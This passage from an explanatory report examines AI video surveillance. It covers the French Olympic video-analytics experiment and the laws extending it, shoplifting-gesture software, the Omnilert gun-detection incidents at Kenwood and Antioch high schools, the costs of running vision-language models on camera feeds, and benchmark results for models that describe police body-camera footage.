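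In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee, 81% approved of AI cameras that detect risky situations without identifying anyone, although 62% thought AI would make general surveillance seem normal. Only one in five said they knew exactly what the Olympic experiment involved, and 32 people visited SNCF's web page about it during the Games.

In *Rapport d'information*, senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) reviewed the same experiment and found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial, with more freedom for operators and better training, public information and evaluation. They noted that every operator wanted to continue, and that the CNIL had generally found in its inspections that the software was being used as lawmakers intended.

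That is a fair reading of an experiment in which most deployments lasted two or three days, but the same reasoning could justify any number of extensions. If operators still don't measure what the software misses, the next results will be too limited as well.

### Two extensions

Parliament's first attempt to extend the experiment failed. Members added an extension to a bill on transport security, but on April 24, 2025, the Constitutional Council ruled that the addition lacked even an indirect connection to the original bill (decision 2025-878 DC). The experiment's original permission had already expired by then. The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, not video analytics itself. La Quadrature du Net (2025) later cited it in a submission to the Council on another law.

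The government tried again in article 35 of its bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in France. In the National Assembly's law committee, one member argued that operators had run short of time in 2024 and should start earlier for 2030. The resulting law renewed the existing framework until 2027, so it is due to expire more than two years before the Games begin.

The 2026 law known as RIPOST went further. The Sénat (2026), the upper house, debated the measure as article 19, whose title referred to both extending and widening the experiment. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) reports that the measure became article 50 of the final law and that the Constitutional Council approved almost all of the law that summer (decision 2026-915 DC).

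| Law | Where police and operators may use the software | Length of each permission | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Olympics law | High-risk sporting, recreational and cultural events, their surroundings and transport | One month, renewable | March 31, 2025 |
| 2030 Winter Games law | Same | Same | 2027 |
| 2026 RIPOST law | Also around buildings and public places at particular risk, whether permanently or in exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable while the threat lasts | 2030 |

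The change in where monitoring is allowed matters more than the change of date. Permission to monitor a football match ends with the match, but a prefect could keep renewing permission for a building that is permanently at risk, because the risk may last as long as the building does. In 2023 the Constitutional Council required that permission stop when the reasons for it disappear, but this offers little protection if those reasons are permanent.

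A ministerial order will list the buildings. In September 2026 La Quadrature du Net wrote that the list was still unknown, as were the suppliers and whether the evaluation committee would continue. La Quadrature is a committed opponent of the software, but its account matches the title the Sénat gave the measure. The account describes no change to the eight events. The extensions bear out the part of the groups' prediction about permanence, although the law still calls the program an experiment.

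### Software that flags shoplifting gestures

French shops have been using behavior detection without any such law. The French company Veesion sells software that analyzes footage from shop cameras and flags gestures that might indicate theft, such as putting a product in a bag. A report for the Assemblée nationale explains that shops exposed to theft or assault may install cameras under rules that date from 1995. Those rules cover filming, and the dispute is about whether they also allow software to analyze what customers do.

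The CNIL told Veesion that, as the law stood, its product did not comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. Veesion asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to suspend that decision. On June 21, 2024, an interim judge refused, finding that none of the company's arguments raised serious doubt about the CNIL's position. Veesion could not rely on the Olympics law, which allowed video analytics only to protect major events.

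La Quadrature writes that the Conseil d'État declared the software illegal, which slightly overstates a ruling on an urgent request. Still, the ruling left shops with no court decision in their favor. The group says shops continue to install the software on a large scale.

Paul Midy, a member of the governing party, introduced a bill to legalize it. The text the Assemblée nationale adopted follows the structure of the Olympics law. It allows software to detect "predetermined" events that suggest a risk of theft and alert staff, and it requires shops to inform customers beforehand. One amendment there proposed copying more of the Olympic safeguards, including a decree issued after consulting the CNIL, trained staff and a published evaluation.

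Opponents thought the bill's language hid what it did. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026), the left-wing member Élisa Martin objected that its introduction described algorithmic video surveillance as "automatic analysis of images." The bill has since stalled. Midy tried to add its contents to the RIPOST law, but the joint committee of the two houses removed them. As of September 2026, Parliament had neither authorized the software nor stopped shops from using it.

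Detection is also harder in a shop than at a stadium entrance. Customers put their hands in their pockets and bags all day, and almost none of them are stealing, so even rare errors would send staff after many honest customers. Identifying theft from a gesture takes interpretation, like deciding whether a bag has been abandoned and unlike detecting whether someone has crossed a line.

### Can a closed list bind a general video model?

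In 2024, the technology's limits helped to enforce the list of eight events. RATP couldn't have added fights without a new detector from its supplier, and it couldn't even detect every event on the list, because Wintics had no weapon detector. A general video model would remove these limits, since it wouldn't need a separate detector for each event.

The Comité d'évaluation said only in a footnote that it expected suppliers to combine language models with vision-language models. It predicted that the combined systems would perform very well but be "complex to regulate".

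A list can still restrict how people use such a model. A supplier could build in eight fixed questions, prevent staff from editing them and forward only "yes" answers. SNCF already did something similar by letting only administrators change the settings. The 2023 law also bars the software from producing any result other than a signal that a listed event has occurred. A model that output "a man in a grey coat is shouting at a guard" would break that rule even if nobody had asked about him.

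Other parts of the law are hard to apply to general models. The law requires training data to be relevant and representative, which an inspector can check for a collection of labelled falls but hardly for the vast mix of pictures and text used to train a general model. It also requires a test under realistic conditions. A model that does well on "Has someone fallen?" might not do well on "Is someone lying on the ground?", so rewording the question could require a new test.

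Checking compliance would also change. An inspector can look at a narrow detector's classes and see that none covers beggars or protesters. With a general model, the inspector would need a complete record of the questions it had been asked. The existing decree requires logs of alerts and of who viewed them, but for a general model, a log of the questions would matter at least as much.

Vague entries on the list would also become more important. The committee warned that an operator could use an ordinary intrusion detector to discriminate against younger or poorer fans by drawing its zone around one stand of a stadium. With a general model, the operator could target those fans by describing them instead of drawing a zone.

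Finally, operators couldn't add to the list, but the government could, since it set the list by decree after consulting the CNIL. RATP staff wanted to add fights and the tracking of individuals without biometrics, and one of them wanted to find unlicensed street sellers. The committee was wary of adding fights because that would require "behavioral analysis", which it said the existing software didn't do. It was using the term narrowly, since walking the wrong way, which was already on the list, is also behavior. If a future decree added fights, operators with a general model could start looking for them the same day.

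## Gun-detection cameras in American schools

The French trial barely tested weapon detection, but American school districts were already running it on thousands of cameras. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells Gun Detect, a narrow detector that scans footage from a school's existing cameras for visible firearms. The company says it has deployed the software in more than 600 schools (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). In January 2025, the software sent no alert before a student opened fire in the cafeteria at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. In October 2025, it flagged a bag of chips at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and police handcuffed the student holding it.

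### From the camera to the police

Baltimore County's public schools introduced Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. An alert is supposed to pass through four steps:

1. The software finds an object that resembles a gun and estimates how likely it is to be one.
2. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images and either discard the alert or forward it.
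3. The school district's safety office validates or cancels the alert.
4. If the safety office validates it, the office calls the county police.

Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations to stay informed, but they aren't supposed to act on an alert themselves.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with three friends after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of what followed.

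| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

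The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation. The Banner, which reported the findings in November 2025, says the principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

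The students' lawsuit says at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them, according to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). Allen told The Banner that he had already put the bag in his pocket. Officers then looked at the picture from the alert, and several concluded that the object looked more like a bag than a gun, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

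The inspector general found that Allen was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly past his fingers, and that the angle and movement of his hand had contributed to the alert. Light reflecting off the bag was also a factor. According to the lawsuit, the alert gave a 90% probability that a gun was present.

### Where human review failed

Omnilert's staff made the first mistake by forwarding the alert. The district's reviewers corrected it within two minutes, although research on vigilance might lead one to expect bored reviewers to make the wrong decision. Their correction didn't reach the officers who were sent.

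The Kenwood alert went to 15 people, five from the schools and ten from the police. Any one of them could have started a police response, so the cancellation was certain to prevent one only if all 15 saw it. Suppose a district sends 2,000 false alerts to 15 people each, and each person wrongly acts on a cancelled alert once in 10,000 times. That would still lead to about three unnecessary police responses on average.

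The warning also became more convincing as people passed it on. The principal had a picture selected by software that regularly sent false alerts. The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which could just as well have come from a witness. A police liaison had helped cancel the alert, but the precinct sent officers anyway.

On November 17, 2026, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on the students' behalf. The complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), alleges that officials used the software with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a protocol, and its designated reviewers followed it, but it did not prevent someone outside the review from sending a cancelled alert to the police.

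District officials said they had trained administrators in person before turning on the system, but investigators couldn't confirm this because the district provided no attendance logs. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, replace text messages with Omnilert's app, and train staff twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators.

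The Lawyers' Committee's *Omnilert*, a web page about the case, proposes automatically recording cancellations in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. These changes seem more likely than training to prevent another incident like the one at Kenwood, because they would work even if a principal missed a message. The students also want a court to bar the county from using the software until the county has adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts.

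Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general said the software "did not show any bias" because it considers objects and not a person's race or gender. But as with Mannheim's stick figures, the software could still make more mistakes about some people than others, for example if it has more trouble telling a dark object from a dark hand. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which a finding about the software can't answer.

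### How often the alerts were wrong

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged in Baltimore County schools. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that the company forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. The lawsuit's claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false goes further than these findings.

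Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags led to a justified call. They don't measure its precision, because some of the other alerts were for replica guns or objects worth checking. The software may have been right that something looked like a gun even when nobody needed the police.

The false alarm rate per minute of footage, though, was probably very low. The district received thousands of alerts over those two years. If that means at least 2,000, and they were the 4% of flags that survived filtering, the software flagged at least 50,000 objects, or nearly 70 a day. Seventy flags a day would keep reviewers busy, but 7,000 cameras running all day record about ten million minutes of footage, so the rate would be only about seven flags per million minutes.

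The 90% score on the Kenwood alert is misleading because it is not the chance that the student was armed. A detector's score usually reflects how closely an image resembles its training examples of guns. The chance that a student is armed also depends on how rarely students carry guns. If the district's other alerts had similar scores, far fewer than 90% of them involved a real gun.

### Why the software missed the gun at Antioch

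On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante in the cafeteria, wounded another student, and then shot himself. Nashville's school district had spent about $1 million on Omnilert's gun-detection software. The day after the shooting, a district spokesperson said it had failed to detect the pistol because the shooter was too far from the camera, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025).

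The farther a gun is from the camera, the fewer pixels the software has to analyze. Suppose a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide, and its view is 20 meters across where the shooter is standing. A pistol 18 centimeters long would cover about 17 pixels. If the software shrinks the picture to a third of its width before analyzing it, the pistol would cover only about six pixels, which could just as easily show a phone.

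Omnilert gives a different explanation in a statement published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. The company says the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria, which was pointed at another part of the room. It believes the shooter kept the gun hidden until he began firing. After the shooting, the same camera detected police officers' drawn guns, which Omnilert cites as proof that the software worked.

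The system detected the police officers' guns, so it was switched on and could detect a gun in plain view. It might still have missed a small pistol across the room. But if Omnilert is right about where the camera was pointed, no software could have found the gun in the camera's footage. In that case, the district missed the gun because of where it had installed the software, and testing the software's detection rate on clear footage of guns wouldn't have revealed the problem.

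Human review couldn't help at Antioch either, because reviewers see only what the software flags and so had nothing to check. At Kenwood, they had a chance to correct the mistake.

Antonyous Henin, a student the shooter wounded in the arm, sued Omnilert and the system's installer in May 2026. Henin argues that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how much its software depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and a visible weapon. No court has ruled on those claims.

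### The order against Evolv

After the shooting, Nashville added Omnilert to more cameras and installed scanners from another company, Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. Evolv's scanners check people as they walk in and can find a weapon under a coat. But they detect only metal, according to a federal complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, so harmless metal objects can also set them off.

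In November 2024, two months before the Antioch shooting, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint accusing Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless belongings. More than 800 schools in 40 states were using the scanners.

In 2022, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that someone later used in a stabbing. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that the school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to a 50% false positive rate. If that means half of all unarmed students set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to find more knives, but acknowledged that it would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require more staff.

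Evolv settled, and the proposed order banned it from making unsupported claims about its products' ability to detect weapons. The order also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, according to GovTech. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supported the settlement as a way to protect both the schools that bought the scanners and their students. The order didn't stop schools from buying scanners, and Nashville soon bought some.

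### Does a false alert cost less than a missed gun?

Baltimore County's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said after the Kenwood incident that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to send an alert for people to check. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Their defense assumes that a false alert does little harm and that missing a gun can lead to deaths.

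That is a good argument for sending doubtful images to a reviewer, but not for sending armed police to a school. If checking an image takes a minute, even a thousand false alerts for every real gun might be worth it. But a false alert that brings police can harm students. At Kenwood, an officer told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." Allen went into therapy and began waiting indoors for his ride home.

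Suppose, using invented numbers, that one police response in 100 involves a real attacker, and that the alert saves a life in one of every 20 such attacks. In 2,000 responses, the system would save one life, and police would confront people who posed no threat 1,980 times. If one of those confrontations ended in a death, the system would save no lives overall, and police would still have pointed guns at the other students. Careful review can greatly improve these odds by stopping false alerts before they reach the police, so the argument depends on that review, which the principal's call bypassed.

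The benefit also depends on how much time an alert gives people to respond. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa reports that Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and usually starts an emergency response in less than 20 seconds. The Antioch shooter fired ten rounds in about 17 seconds, according to Campus Alert Archive's *17 Seconds, 10 Shots, One Tweet*. If he drew the gun only when he began shooting, even a perfect alert might have come too late to stop him, although it could still have shown police where to go.

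Gun-detection cameras could give people inside a school some warning when an attacker comes from outside carrying a weapon openly. Nashville's district pointed to such a case, the 2023 shooting at the Covenant School, a private school nearby. Chad Marlow of the ACLU told CNN that most attackers hide their guns until just before they fire, but his conclusion that the software has "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting is too strong.

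Both Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, said there was no data showing that gun-detection software prevents school shootings. Zimmerman still saw no reason for schools to avoid it if it wasn't too expensive. That would be reasonable if price were the software's only drawback. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, said school and police officials had given him examples of alerts that helped prevent "bad outcomes", but the district didn't describe any of them in its statement.

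## What it costs to have a model watch a camera

The software monitoring Baltimore County's 7,000 school cameras looks only for guns. A general video model could monitor the same cameras for anything the district specified, and anyone can estimate the cost from published prices.

Providers charge by the token, so the cost of showing a model an hour of footage is:

$$\text{cost per hour} = 3{,}600 \times r \times k \times p$$

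Here *r* is the number of frames per second, *k* the number of tokens per frame and *p* the price per token.

Google's developer guide *Video understanding* gives a default sampling rate of one frame a second. Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens per frame by default and 280 at high resolution. At the default settings, an hour of video comes to 252,000 tokens. Google Cloud charges $0.30 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, so the hour costs 7.6 cents.

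A developer using an OpenAI model would send the frames as separate pictures. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* counts a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 1,229 tokens, which cost about half a cent at its rate of $4 per million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million tokens for that model. The last row below assumes that Astra counts pictures the same way as the calculator.

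| Model, at one frame a second | Tokens per frame | Price per million tokens | One hour | One camera for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70 | $0.30 | $0.08 | $662 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70 | $0.75 | $0.19 | $1,656 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 70 | $3.00 | $0.76 | $6,623 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, high resolution | 280 | $3.00 | $3.02 | $26,490 |
| OpenAI, calculator's example | 1,229 | $4.00 | $17.70 | $155,000 |
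| GPT-6 Astra | 1,229 | $10.00 | $44.24 | $388,000 |

Much of the gap between the two companies comes from the size of the pictures. OpenAI's calculator counts one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, then adds 20%. If the operator first shrank each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, each would take about 59 tokens. The cost would fall from $17.70 to about 85 cents, but a person at the far end of a car park would take up fewer pixels.

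The formula covers only input tokens. Flash-Lite's output costs $2.50 per million tokens, over eight times its input price, and Google bills the model's reasoning as output. Suppose software sends the model a question about every ten-second clip, or 360 questions an hour. One-word answers would cost almost nothing, but a 100-token description of each clip would cost 9 cents an hour, more than the footage, and 500 tokens of reasoning per clip would cost 45 cents an hour.

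### Has watching become cheaper since 2025?

Stanley's estimate of roughly ten cents an hour dates from early 2025. Google's documentation from around that time, quoted in Anand's *How does Gemini process videos?*, gave 258 tokens per frame and about 300 per second of video, including sound and timestamps. An hour of video therefore took about 1.08 million tokens, so ten cents an hour implies a price of about nine cents per million tokens.

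Google's guide now lists video at about 100 tokens a second at the default setting, again including sound and timestamps. At Flash-Lite's price, that comes to about 11 cents an hour. The price per token has roughly tripled while the number of tokens has fallen by two-thirds, so the hourly cost has hardly changed, though the model is presumably better. Customers who want 300 tokens a second would now pay about 32 cents an hour.

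### One camera, a city and a guard

A city with 10,000 cameras would pay $6.6 million a year to have Flash-Lite watch all of them around the clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost $16.6 million, and twice that from January 2027, when Google's introductory price ends. Gemini 4 Neon would cost $66 million. For Mannheim's 68 cameras, Flash-Lite would cost about $45,000 a year.

How much a model saves over human watchers depends on how many screens each person watches. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits. Paying agents at that rate to watch one camera day and night would cost $438,000 a year, about 660 times as much as Flash-Lite.

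Each guard in a control room watches many screens. If a guard earns $20 an hour (an invented wage) and covers 27 screens, each camera costs 74 cents an hour, almost exactly the price of Gemini 4 Neon. Flash-Lite would cost about a tenth as much as the guard. But the guard looks at only a few of those screens at any moment, while the model processes a frame from every camera every second.

### Calling the model less often

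Most surveillance footage shows nothing happening, so a motion trigger can save money by calling the model only when the picture changes. If people pass a doorway during 5% of the day, the annual cost of running Flash-Lite on that camera falls from $662 to about $33. But the trigger can miss someone lying unconscious on the ground, because nothing is moving.

Researchers have therefore built less drastic triggers. *MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model always gets at least one frame a second. The software measures how much the pixels change and keeps a running average for the scene. When movement rises far enough above that average, the software samples three frames a second. If the model then scores a frame as probably abnormal, the software goes back through up to 30 earlier frames.

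On a test set of 800 videos, the method took 14.8 hours on one graphics processor, against 71.4 for an older method that describes every sampled frame. The time saving didn't come from the motion trigger, which raised processing time by 6% to 17% and slightly improved accuracy when added to plain one-frame-a-second sampling. The method ranked abnormal frames above normal ones 94.8% of the time for assault but only 59.8% for shoplifting (guessing would give 50% for either). *Efficient Zero-Shot Video Anomaly Detection via Signal-Aware Adaptive Fusion (SAAF)* (2026) describes a trigger that also reacts to gradual changes, which should help with quieter events.

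Another approach is to run a narrow detector continuously and use the general model only to check its alerts. Hamburg's police got 1,140 alerts in three months. Sending ten frames from each to Gemini 4 Neon would have cost about $2.40 in total, plus the cost of the answers. If the model were good at rejecting alerts caused by hugs and handshakes, it could have spared officers most of the 1,100 false alerts.

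However, the general model could not have found anything the narrow detector missed. If the narrow detector catches 90% of fights and the general model confirms 90% of those, the pair catches only 81% of fights. The operator also loses much of the general model's flexibility, because a fight detector won't pass on a clip of someone collapsing.

A third technique divides the video wherever the scene changes and queries the model once per segment. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi et al., 2026) reports that one such method, CPVAD, cut the number of queries on a test set from 146,449 to 5,340. The bill would probably fall by less than this 27-fold reduction, because each query covers a whole clip instead of a single frame.

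Making fewer calls to the model can also ruin the results. *GridVAD* (2026) tested a method that pastes nine frames into one picture. This grid scored 0.40 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Asking about single frames scored 0.69 but needed 4.7 times as many calls. The paper points out that the grid scored more per call, but it still did worse than guessing, which needs no calls.

### Paying once and searching many times

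To make old footage searchable, an operator can process it once and store the result. One option is to store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a small neural network computes from each picture so that similar scenes get similar numbers. To run a search, software turns the user's sentence into numbers and looks for the closest matches, without running a large model on the video. Stored embeddings can also help judge new footage, and *TRACES* (2025) describes a system that retrieves them for this purpose.

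The other option is to store text. NVIDIA's *How Vision Language Models Generate Real-Time Natural Language Descriptions* (2026) advertises software that turns live video into written descriptions for search and alerts. With Flash-Lite, a 100-token description every ten seconds would add about $790 a year per camera to the $662 for the footage. After that, a text search over the whole year costs next to nothing. But it only finds what the model described, so a search for red shoes will fail if the descriptions leave out shoes.

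An operator who hasn't prepared an index can still search selectively. Google offers an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load, and says it uses up to 88% fewer tokens. According to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*, a question about an hour-long video cost Gemini 3.7 Flash about 10 cents in this mode and 25 cents in the standard one. That is a saving of about 60%, perhaps smaller than the 88% partly because the model has to reason about where to look. Savings may be smaller still for surveillance footage, which often has no speech, so the model has no transcript to guide it.

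Google charges half price for work that can wait, which suits searches of old footage better than live alerts.

### Running a model on local hardware

Operators can avoid per-token fees by running an open-weight model themselves. Cavasin and colleagues ran four such models, each with about seven billion parameters, on a workstation with a single RTX 4090 graphics card. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL, could keep up with six cameras at one frame a second.

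Suppose the workstation costs $4,000, lasts four years and uses $500 of electricity a year. Each of the six cameras then costs $250 a year, compared with $662 for Flash-Lite. The saving is useful but moderate, and someone has to maintain the machine. Some operators will care more that the footage never leaves the building and that no provider can cut them off.

### What the price leaves out

The model may be the cheapest part of the system. Mannheim's project reportedly received 1.6 million euros from the state and the city, or about 23,500 euros for each of its 68 cameras. Transmitting and storing the video also adds to the cost. If each camera continuously sends two megabits a second, 10,000 cameras need a network that can carry 20 gigabits a second.

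False alerts can cost more than either. If a model wrongly flags 1% of one-minute clips, as in the earlier example of a town, each camera produces about 14 false alerts a day. If a guard earning $20 an hour spends a minute on each, review costs about $1,750 a year per camera, more than twice the price of Flash-Lite. The city with 10,000 cameras would need 300 people working eight-hour shifts every day to dismiss false alerts. Cutting the false alert rate to 0.1% would save about $1,575 a year per camera, which is more than Flash-Lite itself costs.

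Claims about saved time often leave out the time people need to check flagged frames. Cavasin and colleagues say their most reliable model cut review time by more than 85%, but they calculated that figure by comparing the computer's processing time with the length of the videos, without counting this checking. They acknowledge that constant checking can reduce the time saved.

Police responses cost even more. Sending out two officers for half an hour at $50 an hour each costs as much as 660 hours of Flash-Lite, and that doesn't include the harm to the person they stop, which isn't in any budget.

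### Cost as a protection for privacy

Before computers, police rarely followed anyone for weeks because it took too many officers. In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Writing about cameras, Stanley similarly says that nobody wants to pay officers to stand watch where almost nothing happens.

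Bankston and Soltani tried to quantify Alito's argument by estimating the hourly cost of each way of tracking a suspect, counting staff time, fuel and service fees but not equipment or later review of the data. Over 28 days, secretly following a car with five other cars costs $275 an hour. Following a radio beeper costs about $105 an hour, because two agents still have to drive behind the suspect. A GPS tracker costs 36 cents an hour, because agents only have to install and remove it.

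From this they derived a rule of thumb that if a new technique makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the technique before it, it removes a protection people used to have, and the law should supply a new one. GPS trackers easily pass that threshold, while beepers fall short. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. To the complaint that the rule punishes police for being efficient, they reply that they welcome efficiency, but not a radical increase in police power without a matching legal limit.

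The paper applies its rule only to location tracking and leaves other kinds of surveillance to future work. For behavior, the savings depend heavily on the model and on the human watcher it is compared with. Flash-Lite is about 660 times cheaper than an agent standing on the corner, but only 9.8 times cheaper than the $20 guard watching 27 screens, which just misses the tenfold threshold. Gemini 4 Neon saves nothing compared with the guard.

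The rule is harder to apply when the older technique is a narrow detector. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation, and these detectors may already run on the same cameras for little more than the price of electricity. A general model could easily cost more per hour. Asking a new question has become cheaper, though, because nobody has to train a new detector first. An hourly price doesn't reflect that saving, or the near-zero cost of the thousandth search of an index.

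Cost restrains police only when they are the ones paying. *Surveillance deputies* (2023), an article in the *Law & Society Review*, describes how civilians buy and install devices such as Ring doorbells and the state then seeks the data. If the homeowner has paid for the camera, and perhaps for the analysis too, police can get the results by requesting them.

Cost estimates that leave out human review make behavioral surveillance look cheaper than it is. Unlike a GPS tracker, which produces points on a map, a behavior detector produces alerts that someone has to check. For now, the cost of checking false alerts gives people some protection from surveillance, as the cost of paying human watchers used to, but the people wrongly flagged are harmed. That protection will weaken as models improve, and it has never applied to operators who store the descriptions without checking them.

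Lawmakers could limit surveillance directly instead of relying on its price. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes a cap on how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. A cap would still work if watching were free. It would be fairly easy to apply to detectives searching stored footage, because each query can count as one search. Live monitoring is harder to count, because a question left running on one camera for a year could be one search or, at one frame a second, 31.5 million.

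## How well general models read police and crime footage

The cost of human review depends on how often a model is wrong. The earlier examples assumed a 1% false alarm rate, but researchers have measured error rates on real police and crime footage. These rates vary so much between models and kinds of footage that no single figure describes general video models.

### Describing body-camera recordings

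British police record more body-camera video than anyone watches. In a year-long London trial, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours, and they reported that prosecutors and investigators often couldn't view the footage. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested whether AI could describe such recordings for a reviewer. They knew of no earlier published test of models that analyze the picture in body-camera video and not just the sound.

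The researchers used 27 recordings from 16 UK police forces, totaling 118 minutes. News outlets had published 24 of them and police forces the other three. The researchers cut out studio shots, captions and footage from other cameras. Other AI models drafted a record of when each of 16 types of event occurred, such as Taser use, handcuffing or a roadside stop, and two people then corrected it.

Three of the four systems compared were built on general models that accept video with sound: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and the open-weight Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The researchers built the fourth from a small video-description model and an audio model. In all four, GPT-5 assigned the final event labels from the text output alone, so the scores measure whole systems rather than single models.

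Event F1 measures whether a system reports the right events at roughly the right times. A reported event counts as correct if its type matches a marked event and the two time spans overlap by at least 30% of the total time they cover. Suppose an officer handcuffs someone from second 10 to second 20, and the system reports handcuffing from second 14 to second 26. The spans share six of 16 seconds, or 37.5%, so the report counts. F1 then combines the precision of the reported events, *P*, with the share of marked events that the system found, *R*:

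$$F1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a system reports ten events in a recording with eight marked events, and six of the ten are correct, its *P* is 0.6 and its *R* is 0.75. Its F1 is 0.67, or 67 on a scale of 100.

The unsupported-event rate is the share of reported events that the recording doesn't support. It can disagree with F1, because a report of a real arrest fails the F1 test if its times are too far off. Another AI model judged whether each event was supported. To check this judge, two people labelled 100 events without seeing its verdicts. It agreed with their final labels on 96 events, and it judged one of the 25 events they had counted as unsupported to be supported. They had called only 15 of those 25 plainly unsupported. The other ten were partly right or too unclear to decide, so the rate includes more than invented events.

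| System | Event F1 | Unsupported events | Utterances given to the wrong speaker | Processing time per minute of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 37 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 39 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 24 seconds |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 30 seconds |

Nemotron did worst, and it was the only one of the three general models that police could run on their own computers.

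The speaker errors may be the most dangerous because the words were mostly right. The researchers' system got only 5.7% of words wrong, but it missed more than a quarter of utterances or assigned them to the wrong kind of speaker (officer, member of the public or other). If a transcript labels a bystander's threat as the suspect's, someone who reads it without the recording is unlikely to notice the error.

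All four systems did worst on the three recordings dominated by shouting or crowd noise, where F1 ranged from 37.8 to 49.7. They also scored 13 to 17 points lower on recordings over five minutes than on those under two. That matters because the London officers' recordings averaged about 15 minutes, almost as long as the longest one in the test.

Every system processed footage faster than a person could watch it. But Mustafa and Husain conclude that someone would have to check every output used in a police record, which might shift the work of review instead of removing it. They didn't measure how long checking takes. Each reported event has a timestamp, so a reviewer could jump straight to it. Checking this way would catch false reports but, as at Antioch, would not catch events the system missed.

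A report can also describe a recording accurately and still mislead. In two of the recordings, officers restrain someone who turns out to be the victim. The report "Officers restrain a man" is correct from the start, but for part of the video nothing shows that they have the wrong person.

The results come from a pilot study. The recordings are mostly of severe incidents that made the news, and the models may have been trained on them or on articles about them. People who correct a model's draft may also overlook events that models tend to miss. The researchers ran each system once and used the same recordings to help design their prompts, so their system's 2.5-point lead over Gemini doesn't establish that it is better.

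### Yes-or-no questions about single frames

Every body-camera recording in that test shows a police encounter, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform in live monitoring, where almost all footage is uneventful. The VESSI system, which Cavasin and colleagues tested on UCF-Crime, a public collection of surveillance videos, is closer to live monitoring. It takes one frame a second and gives it to a model with a question such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" The researchers wrote questions for 13 kinds of crime, each in three wordings.

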